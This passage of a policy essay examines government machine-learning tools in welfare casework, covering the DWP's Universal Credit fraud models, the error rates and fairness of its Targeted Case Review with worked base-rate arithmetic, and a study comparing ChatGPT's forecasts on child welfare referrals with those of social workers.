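Critics of risk scores reasonably treat Amsterdam's failure as strong evidence, because the city had followed the usual advice for such projects and, according to the Pulitzer Center, invested "a vast amount of time and money". One city's failure with one model can't prove that the task is impossible, but it does suggest that a test on old files is a poor substitute for a pilot, and that a pilot is useful only if the organisers are prepared to stop. After Amsterdam stopped, caseworkers again decided whom to investigate.

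### Britain's benefit reviews

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning on a much larger population. Its first model assesses the risk of fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, before the department pays (*Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official public record). Advances support new clients, who can wait weeks for their first payment. The model had saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. In October 2025 it was still the only such model in full use, with four more in development or testing.

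The department has analysed whether this model treats groups equally but was slow to publish the results. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal analysis from February 2024, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities in who was wrongly recommended for investigation, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It said that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate, partly because a person always makes the final decision.

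That reply is less convincing for this benefit, because if the department holds up an advance while an officer checks it, an entitled client goes without money in the weeks the advance is meant to cover. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, argues that departments must be open about machine learning if they want the public to trust it.

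The department is also testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. It confirmed the trial in 2026, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. The reviews are part of its Targeted Case Review, which has checked existing claims for mistakes since 2022 and was planned to have 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025. Staff decide what to do about each claim, and the department plans to keep some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters can't work around them.

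Critics say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. IBTimes UK attributes this figure to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group, but does not give the year or the number of reviews. An official report, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), similarly says that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, fewer than the department had expected. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide to the scheme by the charity CPAG, puts the expected share at around 30%.

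If the figure is right, 79 of every 100 people reviewed were receiving the correct amount. They typically still have to send proof of identity and several months of bank statements, and answer questions by telephone. If they miss a deadline, the department may stop their payments. By March 2025 it had reviewed more than a million claims, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). At 79%, about 790,000 of those reviews would have been of people who were paid correctly. If each review took the client two hours, these clients would have spent about 1.6 million hours in total.

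The 79% is the share of reviews that found no error. An honest client's chance of being reviewed can be much lower. Suppose the department receives a million claims, of which 850,000 are correct. If it reviews 100,000 and finds errors in 21,000, it has reviewed 79,000 correct claims, or about 9% of all the correct ones.

Neither shows whether the department is choosing claims well. In this example, 15% of all claims are wrong, so picking claims at random would find 15 errors per 100 reviews, and careful selection adds only six. If 20% of all claims were wrong, careful selection would add almost nothing. The official overpayment rate for Universal Credit, 9.7% in 2024–25, does not give the share of claims that are wrong because it measures the share of money overpaid. The trial therefore needs a randomly selected group of claims for comparison.

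Even the 21 are not necessarily cases of fraud. The department's own staff cause some errors, and other cases may be clients who did not reply, as probably happened in HMRC's child benefit exercise.

DWP argues that reviews also protect clients, since an overpayment that runs for years leaves them with a large debt. This is a good argument for finding the 21 early. DWP claims savings of more than £1 billion over the three financial years to March 2025, while the audit office estimates £581 million for the same period. The difference may be because DWP includes payments it expects to prevent later.

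A better model could also help the 79 in every 100 people whose reviews find no error. If it doubled the share of reviews that find an error to 42%, the department could find the same 21,000 errors with 50,000 reviews instead of 100,000. Or it could keep doing 100,000 reviews and find 42,000 errors, but 58,000 people with correct claims would still be reviewed. The second is more likely. The government wants the reviews to save £13.6 billion by 2030. It has extended them to 2031 and is adding a programme for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, as PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports.

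The Administrative Fairness Lab says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how many clients in each group the department reviewed and how many errors it found. If it reviewed disabled clients twice as often and found errors in 21% of their claims, the same share as for everyone else, the higher review rate might reflect more complicated claims. If it found errors in only 10% of their claims, it would be putting many more of them through a pointless review. The department could publish both numbers without revealing the criteria it wants to hide from fraudsters.

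### Generative AI in casework

The studies so far concern scores, paperwork and defaults. Governments are now buying language models to read files and write summaries, but the evidence about these models rarely covers effects on clients. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (2026) asked 581 social workers and ChatGPT to predict what would happen in 12 anonymised referrals. It graded the predictions with Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A social worker who gave a 70% chance to something that then happened would score 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

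ChatGPT was more accurate than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The study measured only accuracy and did not change the decision for any family. The social workers also had only a written referral, whereas they would normally be able to consult colleagues and make phone calls. The Home Office's asylum pilots measured staff time, officials' opinions and the apparent quality of decisions, but did not track what happened to applicants afterwards.

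A department could find out more by copying the Colorado design, giving officers a generated summary for some households, chosen at random, and comparing what happens to households with and without one. If 5% of refusals are wrong without the summary, the department would need about 6,700 refusals in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 4%, far more cases than the Home Office's pilot had. Somebody would also have to establish the right answer in every case.
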